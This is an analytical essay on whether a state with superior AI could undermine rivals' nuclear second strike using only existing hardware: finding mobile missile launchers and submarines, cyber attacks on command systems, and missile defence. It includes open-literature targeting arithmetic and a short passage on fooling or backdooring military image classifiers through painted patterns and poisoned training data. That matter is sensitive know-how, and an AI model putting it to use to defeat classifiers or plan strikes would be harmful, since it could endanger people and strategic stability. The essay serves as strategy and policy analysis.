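# Can superior AI win a military advantage through software alone?

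## What is a military advantage from software alone?

A military advantage from software alone is one that a state gains by running better artificial intelligence (AI) on the satellites, weapons and networks it already has. The idea attracts attention because a technical lead normally turns into military power slowly. Engineers must design a weapon, factories must produce it in quantity and crews must learn to use it, and a rival can watch much of this and prepare. The physical build-out is the making and fielding of new hardware. The lag is the time between gaining superior AI and being able to use it to military effect against a rival. If AI could do something decisive with equipment already in service, the state could skip the build-out, and the lag might be much shorter.

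### Why a technical lead takes years to matter

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, but it took years to build a large stockpile. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 9 American weapons for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002), a history of the army officers who learned to assemble the early bombs, gives an estimate that 400 were needed to defeat the Soviet Union. The stockpile did not pass 400 until 1951. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in August 1949, so by that estimate the American monopoly ended before the United States had enough weapons to exploit it.

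Assembling the bombs was a problem, as was the scarcity of plutonium and uranium. The standard bomb, the Fat Man, took a team of scientists about a week to put together. It could not be assembled far in advance because its batteries needed a day to charge and a recharge after three days, and heat from the plutonium core would soften the surrounding explosives within hours. In August 1946 Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, warned that the country could produce the parts of a bomb faster than it could collect and train a crew to assemble them. The army formed a special battalion that month. In its first major field exercise, in November 1947, the battalion flew six partly built bombs and a portable workshop to an airfield in Utah and finished assembling the bombs there. The bombers of the day could not fly from the continental United States to Soviet targets and back,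 so the assembly crews had to be ready to do the same work at unprepared bases overseas.

Peacetime programmes are now even slower. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by the auditors of the US Congress, found that major American weapon programmes take an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability. A state in a hurry could presumably move faster, but AI itself may also take time to adopt. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to adopt them at scale often matters more than its ability to invent them.

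### What a software-only route may use

A software-only route turns superior AI into military advantage using weapons, sensors, networks and people that already exist. The state can redirect its satellites, run better programs on recordings from its sonar arrays, fire the missiles it has, break into networks its rival relies on, and give its officers different orders. A plan that has to wait for a new satellite constellation or a fleet of underwater drones does not count as software-only. The computers that run the AI count as existing equipment, since a state without them would have no AI lead to exploit.

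The same proposal often has one version that needs only software and another that needs new hardware. For example, one suggestion is to have AI find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that register the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and from radar satellites that might pick up a wake on the surface. This is a software-only route if it uses existing sensors, but some versions also require building thousands of drones to patrol the oceans.

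Some arguments that AI could upset the nuclear balance depend on building new hardware. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that AI could take over most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, cutting its cost by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors. A longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale), estimates that this build-up would take two to five years once the AI lead became large enough. That is fast for weapons procurement, but long enough for a rival to respond.

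A build-out would also be conspicuous. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation focused on AI risk, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that rivals would see a state filling the sea with sensors or building missile defences, but might not know that it had become much better at analysing intelligence it already collected. A software-only route could therefore be both quicker and better hidden than a build-out.

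The advantage would not be instant, though. Bradbury complained in 1946 about crews, and software needs crews too. Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucratic habit to slow a state down even if the technology arrives suddenly, because a mistake in this field could start a nuclear war.

### Second strike

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that even a very large lead in AI would let one great power dictate to another. The key capability is second strike, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

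Nuclear weapons don't deter an enemy that can destroy them before they are used. This distinction between having weapons and being able to strike back after an attack goes back to the 1950s. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be madness even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that the Soviet Union would attack the bombers first. Even if the ten aircraft were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the crater, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million.

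Wohlstetter had in mind a counterforce attack, which targets an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A splendid first strike is a counterforce attack that destroys or disables all of a rival's nuclear weapons, leaving none for retaliation. States guard against this by hiding and spreading their forces. Russia and China put some of their missiles on mobile launchers, which are trucks that carry, conceal and fire ballistic missiles. The United States keeps bombers at airfields and missiles in hardened silos and on nuclear-powered submarines that survive by staying hidden. Britain relies only on submarines.

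As long as some of these weapons would survive, there is a limit to what a stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy describes the contest between nuclear powers as more a balance of nerves than a balance of power, in which the side that cares more about the outcome, and will run more risk of nuclear war to get its way, tends to prevail. The American economy is some 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot force Russia to give way on matters Russia regards as vital. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have had little success in making North Korea do anything it does not want to do.

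Nuclear deterrence still leaves room for large military gains. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, since nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities over it. A state with far better AI might win repeated proxy wars without attacking its rivals' homelands. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

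### Three ways to undermine retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy the weapons in a splendid first strike. It could block the order to fire by disabling the nuclear command system, which consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communications that a state uses to detect an attack and order nuclear use. Or it could intercept the missiles after launch. In 1958, Wohlstetter had described much the same three points from the retaliating side. Among the hurdles he listed for a retaliating force were surviving the attack, making and communicating the decision to retaliate, and getting its weapons through the enemy's defences.

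Destroying a country's nuclear weapons depends largely on knowing where they are. Silos are fixed, and their positions are known. Mobile launchers and submarines are vulnerable once located, and nuclear powers already have missiles that could hit them. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more data on mobile launchers, from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals, than its analysts can process. In the unclassified models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. Better analysis shrinks that area, so the attacker needs fewer warheads for each launcher. None of this obviously requires new hardware, although existing sensors may not record enough data.

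An attacker could also block the order to fire using existing equipment, at least in part. Command systems run on computers and radio links, and an attacker who finds a flaw in them needs no new weapon to exploit it. Winter-Levy regards cyber attack as the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess from outside. But better software would not make every component vulnerable. A bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit, however clever the targeting.

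In missile interception, by contrast, software can help predict a missile's path and tell a warhead from a decoy, but a physical interceptor still has to hit each warhead in flight. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors designed for intercontinental missiles, each with a 55% chance of a hit. If the defenders fire three at each warhead and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one interceptor hits is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%, and the 44 interceptors are enough for 14 warheads. If perfect software made every interceptor hit, the defenders could stop 44 warheads, but Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200.

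Better code cannot close that gap, and closing it with hardware might take an enormous number of satellites. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for the US Congress, published an estimate for a national missile defence along the lines of President Trump's Golden Dome plan. The office assumed that stopping as many as 10 intercontinental missiles at once from space could take about 7,800 armed satellites, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. So many are needed because satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, and only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. Atmospheric drag would also bring them down within about five years, so the state would have to keep replacing them. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* puts the cost of the satellites at $743 billion of a $1.191 trillion total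 over 20 years. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, objected that the office had to guess at the number and type of interceptors. A better guess might change the total substantially, but the defence would still need hardware.

Missile defence therefore requires a build-out, so it is not a software-only route. Pimpale thinks a first strike is viable only with missile defence, because some weapons will probably survive even a good strike, and he would want around 100,000 interceptors in orbit to catch them. An attacker relying on software alone has only the 44 interceptors on the ground. It would have to depend almost entirely on finding the weapons and blocking the launch orders, and would need to be more certain of success than any attacker has ever been.

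### The claim that AI could do it anyway

People who expect AI to be decisive distinguish two kinds of advantage. Subnuclear dominance is overwhelming superiority in every form of conflict short of nuclear war, with the rival's nuclear deterrent still in place. The string of proxy wars that Goldstein and Salib imagine would be an example. A strategic monopoly is a lead that also cancels the deterrent, so rivals have no means of refusing the holder's demands. Winter-Levy names the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks among those who have written about such complete dominance. The older term for it is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Pimpale requires that the holder be able to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

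The argument for a military advantage from software alone supposes that only one state has AI that surpasses human experts in every field, and that it can run millions of copies. Locating submarines in noisy data and finding flaws in a command network are intellectual problems, and such a state could apply more intellect to them than the rest of the world combined. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares a conflict between a country with such AI and a country without it to a war between humans and mice. He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike missile submarines, influence the people who operate nuclear weapons, or mount cyberattacks on the satellites that watch for launches. He adds that conquest by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment at which a nuclear response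 seemed appropriate, in which case the victim's second-strike forces would be useless even though they were intact.

Amodei does not expect countermeasures to protect a lagging state, because he thinks it could devise them only with comparably powerful AI. The leader may also pull further ahead, since each generation of AI helps to build the next. The nuclear specialists disagree. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point to defences that need no AI, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and launchers that drive faster. If measures like these are enough, a lagging state does not have to match the leader's AI to stay safe. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines that are not connected to any network, and they warn against imagining an AI that can do anything.

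Amodei concedes that the attacks he lists may not be feasible, but he argues that the stakes are too high to rely on their failing. This is a good reason to investigate the attacks, but it is not evidence that any of them would work.

A state with such a lead might also choose not to use it. Winter-Levy observes that the United States had the bomb before anyone else and did not attack the Soviet Union with it, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressor in another war and did not think the public would stand for it. But the United States had only 9 bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, too few to disarm or defeat the Soviet Union, so its restraint in those years is a poor guide to what a state would do with a complete advantage. His other examples, the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan, are better evidence that a state can have technical superiority without political control.

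Whether a route to military advantage requires a build-out depends on what it needs that does not yet exist. It can rely on new algorithms, since the superior AI is meant to invent them. If it needs a new satellite, seabed sensor or interceptor, it must wait for factories to build one. Missing information may also require new hardware, even though it can look like a software problem. Better analysis can recover a faint signal that a sonar array recorded and nobody noticed. But if the submarine was outside the array's range, the recording contains no signal and the attacker needs another array.

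## Can AI find mobile missile launchers with existing sensors?

Better AI could probably find many more mobile launchers with existing sensors than human analysts do today. Keeping an entire launcher force in view would be much harder, and AI could not stop a launcher from driving away while a missile was flying toward it.

To destroy a mobile missile launcher, a state must collect images and signals, recognise the launcher in them, combine reports from different sensors, track the launcher as it moves, and get a weapon to it in time. AI would immediately help with recognising launchers and combining reports, because analysis is the bottleneck in those steps. Collection and tracking depend more on the number of satellites and aircraft overhead, and hitting a launcher depends on the missiles.

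Delay matters at every step because a sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 40 km of where a satellite photographed it an hour earlier, a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. After six minutes, the radius is only 4 km and the area about 50 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so cutting the delay to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth. Software that reads an image in seconds, instead of leaving it in a queue for an hour, therefore greatly reduces the area to search.

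### Collecting images and signals

Optical satellites need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions are met about 30% of the time over land. Using hourly weather data for 2021, they also found that satellites could have observed two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States all at the same time for only 64 hours that year. AI can sharpen a poor optical image, but it cannot reveal a launcher that was hidden by cloud when the image was taken.

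Radar works at night and through cloud. One mode produces detailed images of the ground, and another detects moving vehicles by a slight change in the frequency of the echo. The main difficulty is having enough satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office examined a design with 21 large radar satellites, which would have cost $66–95 billion to build and operate for 20 years. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it could have imaged a given area at a resolution of one metre only 20–40% of the time, and raising that to 75% would have taken 88 satellites. Radar satellites are now far cheaper. Those made by the Finnish company ICEYE cost $5–10 million each, but each surveys the ground at about a hundredth of the rate of a satellite in the 2007 design. Better software could point them at more useful places, but continuous coverage would still take hundreds or thousands.

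Even a satellite in the right place may have no line of sight. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, considered a launcher driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings. The buildings block the radar until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees the radar can't detect the launcher because the echo from the ground almost directly below is too strong. That leaves roughly a one-in-four chance of detection. A steep hillside gives similar protection, and trees on both sides of the road hide the vehicle almost completely. A crew can also avoid detection by the radar's moving-target mode by slowing to less than 2.4 km/h.

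Satellites can also locate a launcher by any radio transmissions it makes. To avoid this, the crew can use land lines or very short bursts, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one. Aircraft can get closer than satellites and stay longer, but they cannot fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and in a war they would have to survive the air defences.

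### Recognising a launcher

Launchers are hard to pick out partly because they are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 300,000 lorries of about the same size. A program that labels each vehicle correctly 99% of the time would find 99 of the launchers, but it would also report 3,000 lorries as launchers. A program that never reported a launcher would label about 99.97% of the vehicles correctly but find no launchers. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, warns that training can push a program towards missing launchers, because it has few pictures of real launchers to learn from and many of everything else. Adding artificial pictures of launchers to the training data can produce false alarms instead.

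Loss was writing about the image classifiers of 2019, and some of these objections are probably out of date. One was that a program, unlike a person, could not infer a vehicle's purpose from its appearance. An AI that surpasses human experts in every field could make that inference. It could also check where each vehicle behind the 3,000 false alarms had spent the previous month, which no team of analysts has time to do.

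Even superior AI could not find a difference that the image does not contain. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images.

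Other kinds of information might have helped. The guards of a disguised launcher carry phones, and its mechanics keep records. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) expects tracking to improve greatly once AI can direct many sensors at the same target and combine their data, including drone video, phone locations, security cameras and hacked computers. No single sensor would be enough. For a state that wants to avoid building a lot of new hardware, combining these sources is probably the most promising part of the search, because much of the equipment already exists and some of it belongs to the rival, such as security cameras outside missile bases. If hacked, those cameras would provide images even in cloudy weather.

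Bracken's claim is a forecast, but the war in Ukraine offers some support for the gain in speed. The Cipher Brief reports that combining government and commercial satellite sources there cut the time needed to pass on intelligence from days to hours or even minutes. By the arithmetic above, a cut that large would make an otherwise useless sighting of a launcher useful. But the satellites were used to find things like troop concentrations and damaged infrastructure, which are much easier to spot than a launcher whose crew is trying to hide it.

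### Tracking a whole force

The best-known argument that concealment is failing comes from political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In a 2017 article, they modelled an American search of North Korea with 20 radar satellites. They calculated that the satellites could cover at least 90% of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Eight radar drones, four of them inside North Korean airspace, could persistently cover about 97% of the roads.

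Loss objects that the model leaves out recognition, since it counts any launcher within a sensor's view as found. Superior AI might largely remove that objection. The gaps between satellite passes are a bigger problem. Fifty passes a day is one every 29 minutes on average. In that time a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 19 km, so it could be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,100 square kilometres. The drones could fill these gaps, but only if they survived over a hostile country. Lieber and Press were fairly cautious themselves. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article for the Belfer Center, says that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", although better sensors and faster processing are making it harder to hide them.

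Gaps in satellite coverage are especially useful to a launcher crew because they are predictable. Satellites follow regular orbits, so the crew can work out when the next one will arrive, drive tens of kilometres before then and hide. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), an unsigned research proposal with tentative findings, describes the search in terms of probabilities. The attacker starts with a map of where each launcher might be. Each pass that finds a road empty rules out part of the map, but the possible locations spread out again during the next gap. The attacker has to track the entire force at once, probably for days or weeks, because some launchers will be hidden when it decides whether to strike. AI could keep the map up to date and choose where to look next, but a launcher that moves only during the gaps stays lost for as long as its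 crew can hide it. The proposal concludes that the radar satellites then in orbit had little or no ability to track launchers.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how many satellites an attacker would need to track mobile missiles. MacDonald simulated different constellations, running each search many times with random variations, then calculated how well the attacker's warheads could cover the areas where the launchers might still be. Tracking required 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars in total. Even then, cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat it, so MacDonald thought current or future radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

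The two models produce different results partly because they address different questions. Lieber and Press asked how much of a small country's road network the sensors could cover with drones overhead. MacDonald asked whether satellites could follow launchers well enough for an attack, including one on a state of equal strength. The evidence on the second question is against a software-only route, because a state without enough radar satellites has to build them.

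A state may build more sensors anyway, for other reasons. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving its surveillance whether or not it wants to threaten other countries' nuclear forces, because conventional war needs the same sensors. Fetter and Sankaran note that China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting. A state that gains superior AI some years from now may already have built many of the sensors.

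### Hitting a launcher that can move

Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. While a missile flies for 30 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 km/h can reach any point in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. Even perfect tracking of the launcher does not help unless someone can redirect the missile in flight. The United States does not equip its nuclear missiles to receive instructions after launch, because it fears that an enemy would interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. A ballistic missile releases its warheads about ten minutes after launch, and they cannot manoeuvre after that. Changing this would mean building new missiles.

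An attacker with existing missiles has to bombard everywhere the launcher might be. Li calculated how many warheads this would take against the DF-31, a Chinese missile whose launcher weighs about 56 tonnes when loaded and travels on ordinary roads. A 100-kiloton warhead destroys such a launcher within 2.875 km, so it can clear 5.75 km of road. China had an average of 0.17 km of road for each square kilometre of territory. If the launcher can travel R km before the warheads arrive, the number needed to cover the roads is

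n = 0.17 × πR² ÷ 5.75

If the launcher can drive in any direction, the attacker has to cover the whole circle it could have reached. Li assigns each warhead about 16.5 square kilometres, to allow for overlap. The table applies both calculations to a launcher moving at 40 km/h. The 14-minute row is Li's own case, in which a submarine 4,000 km away fires a missile at a launcher whose position is known at the moment of firing.

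| Minutes between last sighting and impact | Distance travelled (km) | Area (sq km) | Warheads to cover the roads | Warheads to cover the whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 14 | 9 | 270 | 8 | 16 |
| 30 | 20 | 1,260 | 37 | 76 |
| 36 | 24 | 1,810 | 54 | 109 |
| 60 | 40 | 5,030 | 149 | 304 |
| 90 | 60 | 11,310 | 334 | 684 |

Suppose an attacker takes an hour to act on a sighting and its missile then flies for 30 minutes. The launcher has had 90 minutes to move, and covering the roads it could have reached takes 334 warheads. If AI cuts the hour to six minutes, the attacker needs only 54, a very large gain from software alone. Even with instant analysis, it would need 37 because of the 30-minute flight, and it could get below that only by firing from closer in. With six minutes of analysis and a 14-minute flight from a submarine, it would need about 17.

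Terrain can further reduce the number of warheads needed. In a valley with one road, a launcher can travel 20 km in either direction during a missile's 30-minute flight, and seven warheads can cover that stretch. Fetter and Sankaran estimate several to a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road, but at least several dozen if it can use many roads or drive off-road. Higher speeds increase the number. In Li's 14-minute case, a launcher takes two warheads if it moves at 20 km/h and 40 if it moves at 90 km/h, although driving such a heavy vehicle that fast would be difficult.

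Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect a force of 20 launchers. If the United States knew where they all were when it fired, it could use several hundred warheads to destroy them, since it had 1,632 warheads of this type on its submarines at the time. A small force therefore depends on hiding, and better search software could seriously threaten it. Destroying a large force can also take more warheads than the attacker has. At 54 warheads per launcher, destroying 100 launchers would take 5,400, well above the roughly 3,000 that Li counted on all American submarine-launched and intercontinental missiles.

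All these figures assume the launcher keeps moving. A parked launcher whose crew gets no warning is as easy to hit as a building. Fetter and Sankaran worry that satellites able to detect preparations for leaving base could tempt an enemy to strike before the launchers disperse. AI could immediately help detect these preparations, because watching a few known bases for unusual activity takes far fewer sensors than following launchers across a country. The launchers' owner can respond by always keeping some of them away from base.

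### Camouflage, decoys and tunnels

Some hiding methods work against one sensor but fail against another. Chinese crews cover their launchers with nets that distort the launchers' infrared signature. An awning blocks a camera, but not necessarily a radar. 38 North's *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine* (2020) showed commercial radar images of a North Korean submarine and a test barge under a dockside cover that concealed them from optical satellites. AI that routinely compared optical and radar images of the same place would more often catch objects hidden from only one of the two sensors. The hider could respond by adding jammers or radar-absorbing material.

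A crude decoy can fool a searcher who sees it only briefly. An AI with a long record of images might notice that a decoy never visits a maintenance shed, or that a supposed lorry came out of a missile base. American planners of the 1990s and 2000s wanted a radar system capable of "birth-to-death" tracking of important targets for much the same reason. But the record has to be unbroken. If a launcher and three decoys enter a tunnel and four vehicles come out, the searcher can no longer tell which one is the launcher.

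Someone who knows how an image classifier works can also calculate a pattern that looks meaningless to a human analyst but makes the classifier mislabel the object underneath. A crew could paint one on a launcher to hide it, or on a lorry to turn it into a decoy. An opponent who can tamper with the training images might also plant a backdoor, which makes the classifier ignore any vehicle with a particular marking. There is now a sizeable literature on fooling aerial and satellite image analysis, and *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) cites experiments with both painted patterns and backdoors. The searcher can make such attacks harder by keeping its classifiers secret, using several of them, and checking optical images against radar, which painted patterns do not affect.

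The attacker also has a testing problem. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival may not practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker cannot be confident that its programs will recognise launchers in a war. The attacker could learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war, but not before a nuclear first strike. A smarter AI might anticipate many of the countermeasures, but the attacker would still have to guess which ones the rival had kept in reserve.

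Hiding launchers in tunnels is the simplest defence, since cameras and radar satellites can't see through a mountain. But tunnels can't move, so an attacker can watch the entrances or collapse them. The war with Iran tested how well tunnels protect launchers against such an attacker.

### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

In 1991 the American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed around 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that the coalition's planes had destroyed a single one. Most or all of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar. The United States prepared much more thoroughly for the 2003 war. Fifteen intelligence agencies and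 commands mapped roads and hiding places, but no Scuds appeared, so the preparations went untested.

The United States and Israel did far better against Iran in 2026. They attacked on 28 February and fought until a ceasefire on 8 April. Israel had estimated that Iran had about 470 ballistic missile launchers. Less than two weeks into the war, Israel's chief of staff said that about two-thirds had been destroyed (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, 2026).

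The campaign then slowed. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 13 March that the number of surviving launchers had hardly changed in a week of heavy bombing. Tom Karako told The Philadelphia Inquirer at the end of the month that destroying the remaining missiles and mobile launchers had proved "maddeningly difficult". After five weeks, American intelligence judged that about half the launchers were intact, according to CNN. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours further strikes, also puts the loss at about half.

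The American and Israeli figures differ partly because the two countries counted buried launchers differently. Israel's March estimate of around 60% included about 200 destroyed launchers and another 80 that it had put out of action by striking tunnel entrances. The American figure for intact launchers may include some that Iran could not reach at the time. The distinction matters for deterrence because a trapped launcher can return to service once dug out. Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran's Missiles Aren't Gone* (2026) describes leaked American assessments that Iran had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz by mid-May.

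The attackers had trouble even telling what they had hit. A month into the war, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters that the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles and was unsure about another third. In November, American officials still estimated that between 1,500 and 2,500 remained, according to i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026). Better AI might narrow that range, but it would still have to infer what was inside a collapsed tunnel.

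Much of the success against launchers came from having aircraft overhead. Once most of Iran's air defences were gone, slow surveillance planes circled over known tunnel bases, and jets or armed drones attacked when a vehicle came out. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by To Vima described satellite photographs of launchers near Shiraz that had left their tunnels for a nearby canyon and never got to fire. These sensors and weapons already exist, so an attacker that improved only its software could in principle use the same method. But the method requires control of the air, which no state has over Russia or China. An attacker would have to start a war to gain that control, so it could not win the war in a single strike.

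The campaign against Iran's launchers is an imperfect guide to a nuclear attack. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher from more than two kilometres away, so a nuclear attacker could have hit many launchers that escaped conventional bombs. But it would have had only minutes, whereas the United States and Israel had almost 40 days. Iranian crews also exposed their launchers whenever they came out to fire, and an attacker trying to prevent even the first nuclear launch can't wait for that.

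## Can AI find missile submarines with existing sensors?

AI could help existing sonar detect submarines from further away, but probably not far enough to find them across an open ocean. A missile submarine is harder to find than a mobile launcher because cameras and radar, which are important for finding launchers on land, are almost useless once a submarine dives. The attacker has to listen for it, and most of the ocean has no sensor close enough to pick it up.

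### Why the search depends on sound

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves within a few centimetres of the surface. Blue-green light travels further, but even in very clear water it fades within a few hundred metres. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres. That makes sound the most effective way to detect things underwater, as David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering at City St George's, University of London, points out.

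Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. It can find a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it has time to move away. Passive sonar only listens, using underwater microphones (hydrophones), usually arranged in long rows (arrays), to pick up noise from a submarine's propeller and the machinery that turns its reactor's heat into motion.

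Missile submarines now make little noise for sensors to pick up. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, notes in the review *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) that nuclear submarines are now so hard to detect that they occasionally run into each other. A British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

### What better software can improve

The passive sonar equation shows where software can help. In words, start with the submarine's noise, subtract the sound lost on the way and the background noise, then add the gains from using many hydrophones and from processing the recording. The sonar detects the submarine if the result is at least as high as a set threshold. In symbols:

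SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

Every term is in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power and 3 dB means about double.

| Term | What it measures | Can better software change it? |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | Noise the submarine makes | No. It depends on the submarine's design, upkeep and speed |
| TL, transmission loss | Sound lost between submarine and sensor | No. It depends on the distance and the water |
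| NL, noise level | Background noise from ships, waves and animals | No |
| AG, array gain | Advantage from combining many hydrophones | Slightly. It depends mainly on their number and spacing |
| PG, processing gain | Advantage from analysing the recording | Yes |
| DT, detection threshold | How far a signal must stand out before the system reports it | Yes, but lowering it causes more false alarms |

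Suppose a sensor can detect a certain submarine 20 km away, and new software adds 5 dB of processing gain. The sensor can then tolerate 5 dB more transmission loss. If sound spreads equally in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 × log₁₀(distance), so the detection range grows by a factor of 10^(5/20), or about 1.78, to about 36 km. The area each sensor covers grows from about 1,260 to 3,970 square kilometres. Ignoring overlaps, the number of sensors needed to cover 10 million square kilometres of ocean, slightly more than the area of the United States, falls from about 8,000 to about 2,500.

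Saving 5,500 sensors through a software update would be remarkable, but the attacker would still have to build many more, because no navy is known to have anything like the 2,500 still needed in the open ocean. To do the job with 100 sensors, each would need a range of 178 km. That would take 19 dB of extra gain, enough to detect a signal about 80 times weaker.

The 5 dB is only an illustration, since navies keep their real figures secret. To get the same gain from hardware, a navy would need about three times as many hydrophones in each array. It could also listen for longer, but a simple detector that adds up sound energy would need about ten times as long to gain 5 dB, and the submarine is moving. Stefanick adds that random changes in the water scramble the signal over time and distance, which limits both methods. Software already uses both, and outsiders don't know how much improvement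 is left for AI to find.

Real oceans also differ from the simple model. Temperature and pressure bend sound, and the surface and seabed can confine it to a layer. In an ideal layer, the loss is only 10 × log₁₀(distance), so a 5 dB gain would extend a 20 km range to 63 km and cut the number of sensors to about 800. Other conditions make the search much harder. Stefanick cites measurements off Hainan Island, in the South China Sea, where a small change in direction altered the transmission loss by 20 to 30 dB. Under spherical spreading, an extra loss of 20 dB would cut a 20 km range to 2 km. Background noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps some of its missile submarines, has been rising by about 10 dB a decade as shipping increases. At that rate, it would cancel a 5 dB gain in five years. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming seas will also affect how sound travels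 and how well submarines can hide.

Better software would help most where sensors already exist. The Miyako Strait, between the East China Sea and the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. Stefanick cites Chinese naval researchers who estimated that a large American seabed array, listening for steady tones from a slow submarine's machinery, could detect it there at 30 to 63 km. They estimated a range of only 1 to 6 km for an array towed behind a ship. Two to five seabed arrays could therefore span the strait, and a few extra decibels from software alone might close a gap between arrays already in place. However, a submarine that never leaves its home waters need not pass through the strait.

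### False alarms and tracking

Lowering the detection threshold could extend the range, but it would also cause more false alarms. A search over a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. A system that makes a million decisions an hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, will produce 24 false alarms a day on average. As with launchers, real targets are rare, and someone has to investigate each report.

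False alarms also interfere with tracking. A tracking program links successive detections into a path that a submarine could have followed. When many detections are false, the program can link them into convincing paths for submarines that do not exist, or add a false detection to a real submarine's path and lose track of the submarine. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. This is a serious objection to the idea that a state could find submarines just by applying far more intelligence to its data.

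A superior AI could still reduce false alarms, for example by recognising a particular fishing boat or noticing that a supposed submarine had started to behave like a whale. Stefanick finds that neural networks work best on sonar when engineers combine them with knowledge of ocean physics, but that they still do worse as the signal gets weaker. Those networks were much less capable than the AI assumed here, so their failures do not show how well such an AI could do, but the limit on tracking applies to any program.

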